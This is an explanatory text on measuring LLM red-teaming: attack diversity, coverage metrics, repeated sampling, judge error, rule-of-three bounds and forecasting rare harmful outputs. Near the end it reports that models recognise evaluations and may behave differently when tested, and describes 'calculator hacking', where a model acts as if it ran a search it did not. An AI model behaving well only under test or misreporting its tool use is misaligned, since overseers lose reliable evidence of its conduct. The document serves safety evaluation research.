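The attacks more likely narrowed because similar attacks kept working than because the target's training closed off all but a few routes. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that a new attack was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. Tava also kept the target fixed in one run to test the effect of its training, and the attacks narrowed even sooner. Halfway through, they had kept 50% of their original spread, compared with 89% against a target that was still learning. Both runs ended at just over half.

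By the end of the run with a learning target, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, but the attacker was abandoning others that still succeeded 52% of the time. Each condition had only one run, and the runs had already diverged before their conditions differed, so the timing could partly be chance.

Large developers have had the same problem. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, ended up using a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single model. It also reports that Google DeepMind rewards its own red-teamer for using fundamentally different techniques rather than new wordings. Rewarding diversity can help, but not reliably. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a diversity term slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of request it had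 trained on but raised it on other kinds. With different settings, the same term made training collapse.

### Measuring coverage and diversity

To measure coverage, someone first has to divide the space of prompts into cells. There are then two quantities to report:

coverage = cells tested / all cells,

failure coverage = cells with at least one failure / all cells.

Researchers often call both of them "coverage". Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the second kind in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They choose six threat categories in advance and calculate the share in which at least one attack scores above a threshold. Six successful attacks, one in each category, are therefore enough for a score of 100%, however much of each category remains unexplored. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) does much the same with policy categories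 and, optionally, languages, and points out that a higher figure can mean either a better red-teaming method or a less safe model.

Measured coverage can depend heavily on the choice of cells. Sixty prompts in 60 different cells cover about 10% of a 25 by 25 grid, but the same prompts could cover all of a 5 by 5 grid. Researchers have also defined the space in other ways. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage by the patterns that prompts produce inside the model. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), a contest to find faults in an in-car assistant, pooled the failing inputs from all the entrants and sorted them into clusters. It scored entrants by the clusters they had reached, so a kind of failure that every entrant missed would not lower anyone's score.

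Diversity measures compare the failures with one another, so they don't need a complete list of cells. One is the entropy of the topics,

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t) / log |T|,

where p(t) is the share of the failures in topic t and |T| is the number of topics. If 100 failures fall into four topics as 70, 20, 5 and 5, then H is 63%, and an even split gives 100%. This measures how evenly the failures are spread, not how far. If T contains only the topics that the search reached, 50 failures in each of two topics score 100%, even if the search never touched a dozen others.

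Another common measure is the average distance between the failing prompts, but the result depends on how distance is defined. In Tava's second experiment, the average distance between embeddings fell by about half, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed. The embeddings are probably the better guide here, because two paraphrases can share almost no three-word sequences and still make the model fail for the same reason. But longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, and in two of the three runs in Tava's first experiment the attacks roughly doubled in length. When the comparison covered only attacks of similar length, the loss of diversity was 28% to 32%. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds that embedding distance also reflects what an attack asks for, which can hide that the method is always the same.

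Testers can also estimate how much a search has not yet found. If a tester has sorted n failures into kinds and has seen f₁ of those kinds exactly once, the Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as f₁/n. With 200 failures and 12 kinds seen once, the estimate is 6%. This too depends on how finely the failures are sorted. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the formula to a different problem, found that with very fine groups nearly every item counted as new, so the estimate stayed near 100%. The formula also assumes that the failures are random draws from one unchanging source. A search that keeps returning to its past successes could produce a very low estimate only because it has stopped looking elsewhere.

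### A map with 625 cells

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, built a search that aims for coverage directly. They describe each prompt by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how indirectly it puts its request and one for how much authority its writer appears to have. Dividing each scale into 25 steps gives a grid of 625 cells. The search begins with 100 varied prompts, then repeats these steps:

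1. It picks one of its stored prompts at random and alters it.
2. A language model places the new prompt on the grid.
3. The target model responds, and two judge models score the response for ten kinds of harm. The highest of these scores becomes the prompt's score.
4. The search stores the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there.

Each prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so a very successful attack in one area doesn't concentrate the whole search there. The researchers gave this method and several others 15,000 queries each, and counted a cell as failing if its score was above 0.5.

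| Search method | Llama-3-8B: coverage | Failing cells | Highest score | GPT-OSS-20B: coverage | Failing cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5% | 30 | 1.00 | 1% | 3 | 0.97 |
| Branching search for successful attacks | 42% | 255 | 1.00 | 26% | 68 | 1.00 |
| Repeated refinement of each attack | 61% | 291 | 1.00 | 63% | 73 | 1.00 |
| Cell-by-cell search | 63% | 370 | 1.00 | 36% | 146 | 1.00 |

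The paper includes a fifth method, but its results for Llama-3-8B can't be right, because they list 173 failing cells out of only 45 tested.

On Llama-3-8B, every method, even random prompting, reached the highest possible score. A developer who looked only at the worst response would see no difference between a search that covered 5% of the grid and one that covered 63%.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the method with the best coverage did not find the most failures. Repeated refinement tested 395 cells and found 73 failing, while cell-by-cell search tested only 227 and found 146. The totals don't show whether the extra failures lie in the 230 cells that repeated refinement never reached or in cells where it tried a few prompts and missed the ones that cause failures.

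Blank cells are also ambiguous, because the settings for the cell-by-cell search list a minimum score of 0.05 for filling an empty cell. A prompt that draws a response safe enough to score below that presumably leaves the cell blank, as if nobody had tested it. This might help explain why the same search filled 36% of the grid for GPT-OSS-20B and 72% for GPT-5 mini, even though a prompt's position in the grid doesn't depend on the model that receives it.

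No method found a failing cell for GPT-5 mini, whose scores never rose above 0.50. This is good evidence that the model is safer, but the 0.50 ceiling may come from the scoring method. The settings appear to weight the judges' votes and stated probabilities equally. If so, a response that both judges voted safe could score at most 0.50. The score therefore partly reflects the judges' confidence, and a score of 1.00 doesn't necessarily mean the worst possible harm.

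The map also depends on the judge and varies by chance between runs. Replacing the ten-harm score with an ordinary toxicity classifier left coverage almost unchanged, but reduced the number of failing cells from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. Munshi and colleagues tested five more models with smaller budgets and three runs each. Coverage for one of them, Mistral Large 3, averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a single run could be very misleading.

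Two features leave out most of the differences between prompts. A question about painkiller doses and a request for malicious software can be equally direct and claim the same authority. They would then share a cell, and the map would keep only the one with the higher score. A developer who fixed that problem might not know about the other.

Each added feature multiplies the number of cells, so the queries soon run out. With 625 cells, 15,000 queries allow an average of 24 per cell. Mapping each of the ten kinds of harm separately would reduce that to 2.4, and a third feature with 25 steps would create 15,625 cells, more than there are queries. A search could test fewer cells if each result helped predict the results in neighbouring cells, but on GPT-OSS-20B small changes in the prompt could switch the model between safe and harmful responses.

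### Learning from other models' failures

Past results from other models can also help predict where a new model will fail. ProEval, a system from Google DeepMind, builds a Gaussian process from these results to help estimate the new model's overall failure rate and find individual failures.

Suppose N models have already answered the same M questions, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if model i failed question j and 0 if it didn't. Before testing a new model, ProEval expects its score on question j to be mⱼ, the average of yᵢⱼ over the N models. The connection between questions j and l is their covariance,

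k(j, l) = Σ (yᵢⱼ − mⱼ)(yᵢₗ − mₗ) / (N − 1),

where the sum runs over the models. If the models that fail one question usually fail the other, the covariance is positive, and a failure on the first raises the estimate for the second. The two questions needn't have similar wording. If no other model has answered the questions, ProEval has to rely on text embeddings instead.

The past models have to resemble the new one. ProEval groups models by their results on other tests, uses only the models in the new model's group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three members. Huang and colleagues found that learning from unsuitable models could make the error up to 100 times as large.

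To estimate the failure rate, ProEval uses Bayesian quadrature, which means that it averages the Gaussian process's predictions over all the questions, including the ones it hasn't tested. If μ(j) is the current estimate for question j and k now stands for the covariance that remains after the tests so far, then

estimated failure rate = (1/M) · Σ μ(j), variance = (1/M²) · Σ Σ k(j, l).

The developer next asks the question that would reduce this variance most. The developer can choose many questions before seeing any answers, as with batches in level-set estimation.

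This is an efficient way to measure a rate, but it can leave unusual cases untested. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into a group of 900 and an unusual group of 100. The model either passes or fails all the questions in a group, and its results on the two groups are independent. If both results are equally uncertain, with variance v, the variance of the overall rate is 0.81v + 0.01v, so one reliable test from the large group removes 81 times as much variance as one from the small group. A developer who stopped after testing the large group would have a good estimate of the overall rate but no information about the 100 unusual questions.

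Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of the questions in each of nine datasets. The version of ProEval that learns from other models' scores was off by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points, while random sampling's average error ranged from 4 to 11. On the four datasets where they counted the tests needed to get within one point, ProEval often needed one or two, and the alternatives needed 8 to 65 times as many. Two tests provide little information about a model, so nearly all the information must have come from the other models. The estimate would be much less reliable for a model with a new kind of weakness. The paper's error bound is useful only if there are more past models than questions, and the experiments used 16 models in total.

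### Sampling inside the probable failure region

To find individual failures, ProEval first asks which prompts probably fail, then tests the most uncertain of them. With a failure threshold of λ, a prompt with estimated score μ and standard deviation s gets the priority

s² if μ + β·s ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise,

where β controls how readily the search considers doubtful cases. The table compares this rule with the ambiguity score from level-set estimation, for four invented prompts with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.

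| Prompt | Estimated score | Standard deviation | ProEval's priority | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.35 |

ProEval would test prompt 2, which probably fails but has an uncertain score. Level-set estimation would test prompt 3, which has the highest ambiguity. ProEval ignores prompt 3 even though it has a 43% chance of failing. ProEval's rule therefore explores the whole probable failure region, including parts far from its edge, so it doesn't locate the edge precisely. With β = 1, prompt 3 would qualify and ProEval would test it first, so a developer can shift the search towards doubtful cases by changing β.

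An existing set of prompts may not contain every kind of failure, so ProEval can also write new ones. It gives a language model several prompts that probably cause failures and asks for a harder one. The new prompts tend to copy the subject of the examples, so a third version also assigns each new prompt a topic. It treats the topics as arms and chooses among them with UCB1, a relative of the KL-UCB algorithm described earlier. UCB1 always picks the topic with the highest value of

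share of tests that failed + √(2 log t / n),

where t is the total number of tests so far and n is the number on that topic.

UCB1 is designed to keep regret low, so in the long run it concentrates tests on the topic that fails most often, which is the problem that dividing the search into topics was supposed to solve. Suppose one topic has a failure rate of 40% and nine others have 5%. With a budget of 100 tests, the square-root term dominates, and each of the nine gets about 9 tests, close to an equal share. With 100,000 tests, each gets only about 170, while an equal share would be 10,000. With the same budget, a topic in which one prompt in 1,000 produced lethal advice would get about 130 tests, which would have roughly a 13% chance of finding such a prompt. Huang and colleagues ran only 100 tests at a time, so their results don't show how much a long search would neglect these topics.

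They tried the three versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures below are the share of tests that found a failure.

| Method | General reasoning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions chosen at random | 17% | 7% |
| Existing questions chosen by ProEval | 48% | 30% |
| New questions without guidance | 30% | 7% |
| New questions based on probable failures | 40% | 28% |
| New questions based on probable failures, with assigned topics | 26% | 31% |

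The rule for choosing prompts clearly works on these tasks, but the value of assigning topics is less certain. On general reasoning, assigning topics reduced the rate of finding failures by about a third, to below the rate for questions written without guidance, and raised a combined diversity score only from 0.71 to 0.74. On mathematics, it slightly increased the rate of finding failures and left diversity the same.

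A failure in these experiments was a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question or a mathematics problem. Huang and colleagues used their safety datasets only to estimate failure rates, and there a failure meant that the model's judgement of safety disagreed with people's, not that the model produced a harmful response. The experiments therefore don't show whether ProEval would find harmful responses as efficiently as it finds wrong answers. The method depends on models failing on the same questions, which is plausible for hard mathematics but less so for safety, because developers train their models to refuse in different ways.

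### One prompt, many responses

A map over prompts can also miss failures in prompts that it has already tested. The cell-by-cell search judged each prompt by a single response, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a fraction p of its responses are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from each of four public collections, sampling many responses to each request. With 16 responses per request, an average of 45% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as harmful. The average rose to 70% with 64 responses and about 97% with 1,024.

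If p were the same for every request and model, a 45% success rate at 16 samples would imply 91% at 64. The actual figure is 70%, so some requests produce harmful responses far less often than others. Whether such a request belongs to the harmful region depends on the rate of harmful responses the developer chooses as the threshold. If the threshold is one in 1,000, almost every request in these collections is in the harmful region.

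Most of the 1,024 responses to a well-defended request are nearly identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues therefore developed a method that begins many responses, drops those that resemble others early on and completes only a varied few. It found a failure for 83% of requests when it completed 16 responses and for 96% when it completed 64, which is close to the result of completing all 1,024. It took 8% to 29% of the time needed to complete them all. Because the method favours unusual responses by design, it can't be used to estimate how often users would see a harmful one.

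The variety also made the failures more useful for fixing the model. The researchers trained copies of a model to avoid harmful responses found by different methods, then attacked each copy with 64 random samples per request. The original model failed on 75% of requests. A copy trained on failures from random sampling failed on 36%, and one trained on the more varied failures failed on 24%.

The judge's errors matter more as the number of samples grows. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and a model gives 1,024 harmless responses to each prompt, about 64% of prompts will appear to have produced a harmful response. Repeated sampling also doesn't replace the search for new prompts. On one larger model, 1,024 samples produced a failure for only 56% of the requests in one collection. A small change to the prompts raised this to 99% with 64 samples.

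### What red-teamers are asked to find

Red-teaming starts with written instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions were simply to find bad behaviour of any kind, while others covered a single risk, divided into subcategories. They ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not include a definition of harm.

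The researchers then tested whether these differences matter. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic and Meta had written for human red-teamers, and had a language model revise each set to target autonomy, physical or psychological harm. They named the harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI red-teamer followed each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models. The experiment therefore shows how the instructions affect an AI red-teamer, not the people they were written for.

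| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a subcategory | 16.1% |
| Names a specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of detail depended on the subject. For autonomy and physical harm, more specific instructions led to fewer successes. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific level. The results for examples and definitions are less certain because each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, so any other difference between those texts could be responsible.

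Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of the instructions with the effect of the target model. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A developer who compared two models using different instructions for each could easily mistake one effect for the other.

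They conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed. But the basic point is clear without an experiment, since red-teamers told to look for physical harm will seldom report psychological harm, and their results can't show that it is absent. The size of the effect on people is still unknown. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may make an AI attacker more cautious, but it may also help a human red-teamer recognise a failure they would otherwise overlook.

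## What does a test that finds no harm prove?

Some red-teaming exercises end with no harmful responses. How reassuring that is depends first on the number of attempts. Surgeons have a similar problem. As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons reported long series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In response, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simple formula for the highest complication rate consistent with such a record.

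### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no harmful response is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact expression for small medical studies, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend 3/n when n is above 30. Finding no harm in 300 trials therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million trials with no harm.

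The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. The limit only makes higher rates implausible, because if the rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one harmful response.

Even a low rate of harmful responses matters when many people use a model. If one response in a million is harmful, a billion prompts lead to about a thousand harmful responses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent once models are in use. Public tests are much too small to rule out such low rates. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, has 520 harmful requests, and Kaur calculates that if none of them produces a harmful response, the upper limit on the harmful rate is one in 174. At that rate, a million requests of the same kind would produce more than 5,000 harmful responses.

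### How far a clean result should shift belief

The rule of three gives a limit on the rate. Kaur also works out how strongly a clean result favours a safe model over a risky one. Suppose the risky model has a harm rate of p and the safe one has half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The ratio of the chance of a clean result from the risky model to the chance of one from the safe model is

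Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

If Λ is 1/10, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is the risky one to a tenth of what they were. Researchers often count such evidence in bits, one for each halving of the odds.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Evidence from a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
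|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.4 bits | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.04 bits | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 138,629 | 921,028 |

If a risky model has a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the tested model is risky to about a fourteenth of their previous value. If the harm rate is 0.01%, the same result cuts those odds by less than 3%, because even a risky model would usually pass.

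The same formula shows which harms are too rare to test for with a given number of prompts. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds that the model is the risky one. Then e^(−np/2) must be no more than 1/2, so p must be at least 2 log 2 / n, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer than that, a clean result can't shift the odds enough. This threshold doesn't depend very much on the assumptions. It rises to about 4.6 in 100,000 if the odds must fall tenfold, and drops to 0.7 if the risky model is compared with one that never does harm.

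The shift in the odds that a developer needs from a test depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, the developer needs the test to shift the odds 100-fold toward safe.

Kaur uses these results to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless, and the defence succeeds for common harms. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. But both results favour the safe model, because the risky model would fail about five times on average and the safe one between two and three times. The comparison doesn't mean that a developer can disregard the failure, because a reproducible failure proves that the model can produce that output, and no number of clean trials can prove that it can't.

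### Prompts that are too much alike

Test prompts are seldom independent, because testers often write many variations of one template. If each group contains m prompts and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate after a test that finds no harm then rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

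Sampling several responses to each prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three samples, while several failed all three times. Three responses to each of 500 prompts therefore provide less evidence than 1,500 independent trials.

Published results can leave the number of trials unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

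A clean result also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

### Why a high attack success rate can be worth little

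Red-teamers who adapt their attacks can learn much more from each trial than a fixed list of prompts allows. Let q₁ be the chance that a search finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. The second chance needn't be zero, since an acceptable model may fail occasionally and a judge may flag a harmless response. If the search finds nothing, the evidence in favour of safety is

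log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits.

The table compares three searches with invented rates. The first two pairs of rates are Kaur's.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Evidence of safety if the search fails | Evidence of danger if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.6 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 30% | 1% | 0.5 bits | 4.9 bits |

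The top two searches both have a 90% attack success rate against the unsafe model, but when they fail, one provides more than five times as much evidence as the other. A developer can't tell which kind of model they have tested by using a search that succeeds against nearly everything. The search with a 30% success rate is almost as informative as the 85–90% search when it finds nothing, and far more informative when it finds something.

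When the harm rate is 0.1%, one failed attempt by the best of these searches provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list. But an attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who writes 100 prompts, each in response to the last answer, has completed only one trial. A second trial would require a fresh start, with a different expert or at least no information from the first.

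To use the formula, a developer needs to know q₁. They can measure it by running the search on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur calls such a model a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often the search succeeds against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

### The scoring rule decides what counts as harm

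All these calculations start with a count of harmful responses, and the count depends on who or what judges them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviews 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from an earlier paper or left it to the model that scored the responses.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The responses came from an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and counted 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses as successful attacks. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

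The judges were unanimous on 928 of the responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes, so the judges disagreed most often on the cases that determine the success rate. In one disputed case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody.

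Two judges disagreed about which model was safer. One found more successful attacks on Llama 2 than on Llama 3 (4.4% to 1.9%), though that gap could be chance. The other found more on Llama 3 (7.7% to 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% if only scores of 5 did. Large differences appeared whichever judge was used, however. All eight judges found a second attack far more successful than this one.

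Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught) · α + (share of harmless responses flagged) · (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. They give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

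False alarms are the main problem when harm is rare. If the true rate is one in a million and a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. Misses matter more after a clean result, because the upper limit on the harm rate becomes roughly 3/n divided by the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. One of the eight judges caught 27 of the 48 labelled successes. With that judge, a clean result on 520 prompts would give a limit of about 1% instead of 0.6%. Another judge caught 13, which would raise the limit to about 2%.

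A broader scoring rule can also make rare harms easier to study. If a judge counts early signs of a serious failure as well as the failure itself, the measured rate goes up and a smaller test becomes informative. But the test then measures how often the signs occur, and the developer still has to show that the signs predict the failure.

### Extending the tail

A clean result discards some information. Two prompts may both draw refusals in a test, although one would lead to a harmful response once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures that haven't happened yet. While ProEval estimates a model's average failure rate, this method forecasts the probability of harm for the worst query among many more than the developer has tested. It works as follows:

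1. For each test query, the developer estimates p, the probability that a response shows the harmful behaviour.
2. The developer converts p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, the developer fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in 100,000, would reach.

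The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where Q(n) is the probability of harm that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k are constants from the fitted line. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10^−6, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^−2.7, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or one in 60. If the developer had sampled each of the 1,000 test queries only once, the result would almost certainly have been clean.

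Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

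The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimating less often is safer, but a developer still can't tell in advance which forecasts are badly wrong.

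For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is quick but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The probabilities in that test were probably much larger, which limits how far off an estimate can be.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. They also extended to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

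### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast needs a probability for each query, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to get one. If a harmful response comes up once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will usually contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an unsafe version of the model instead, which they make by altering its internal activations. They then correct for the change:

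estimated probability of harm = (1/k) · Σ [p(y) / q(y)] · h(y).

The sum runs over k responses from the unsafe version. For each response y, p(y) is the probability that the original model would produce it, q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h(y) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 250 of 500 responses are harmful, and the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. The estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples.

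Like Hajra and colleagues, Angell and colleagues found that repeated sampling exposes many more failures. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but when sampled 10,000 times per question, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

Rewording a question also had a large effect. For one question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could confirm the smaller figure by direct sampling, but the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner.

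The researchers also used these estimates to predict the worst risk among queries they had set aside. They randomly split a collection of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so most of the questions probably appeared on both sides of the split. Predicting the risk of queries on new subjects would be harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

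*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many responses a model will generate to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. It gives a lower bound on this number for each new prompt, which a developer could use to limit repeated attempts or add safety checks.

So far, even smaller probabilities can be estimated only for very simple models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random input makes a model choose one particular next token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for a suitable input often find none and estimate the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead break the event into stages, each much more likely than the whole. For example, a chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten.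 At each stage, their algorithm keeps the internal states that have come closest to the event and generates new ones from them.

The models tested had one, two or four layers, while large language models have dozens, so the results are weak evidence about a commercial system. The comparison of methods is still useful. The staged method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, a competing method that tended to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that method.

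### Does the model behave the same way when tested?

The rule of three and the forecasts assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If a dangerous model can recognise a test, more prompts may not help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it would recognise the whole test and behave well throughout. It would pass at least 10% of the time, however many prompts the test contained, so a clean result could never cut the odds that the model is dangerous by more than a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits.

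Models can recognise many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked doesn't show that a model behaves differently in one, but mentions of being evaluated did appear in the model's written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

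Williams and colleagues therefore test new models on real conversations. They take conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. The models showed signs of suspecting a test nearly as rarely as in real use. The rate of bad behaviour in these responses is also a direct forecast of the rate after release, and OpenAI can later check the forecast against the actual rate.

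Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates that followed. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

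Williams and colleagues also calculated that, in a sample of about 700,000 real responses, a new kind of misbehaviour would have to occur in roughly 0.003% of responses, or one in 35,000, for them to notice it. The rule of three would give about one in 230,000 for a sample of that size, but it applies to a single known kind of harm. Their calculation allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and assumed that the audit would recognise one only after it had appeared ten times.

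A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. They acknowledge that this method would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use it.

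## How should a fixed feedback budget be divided?

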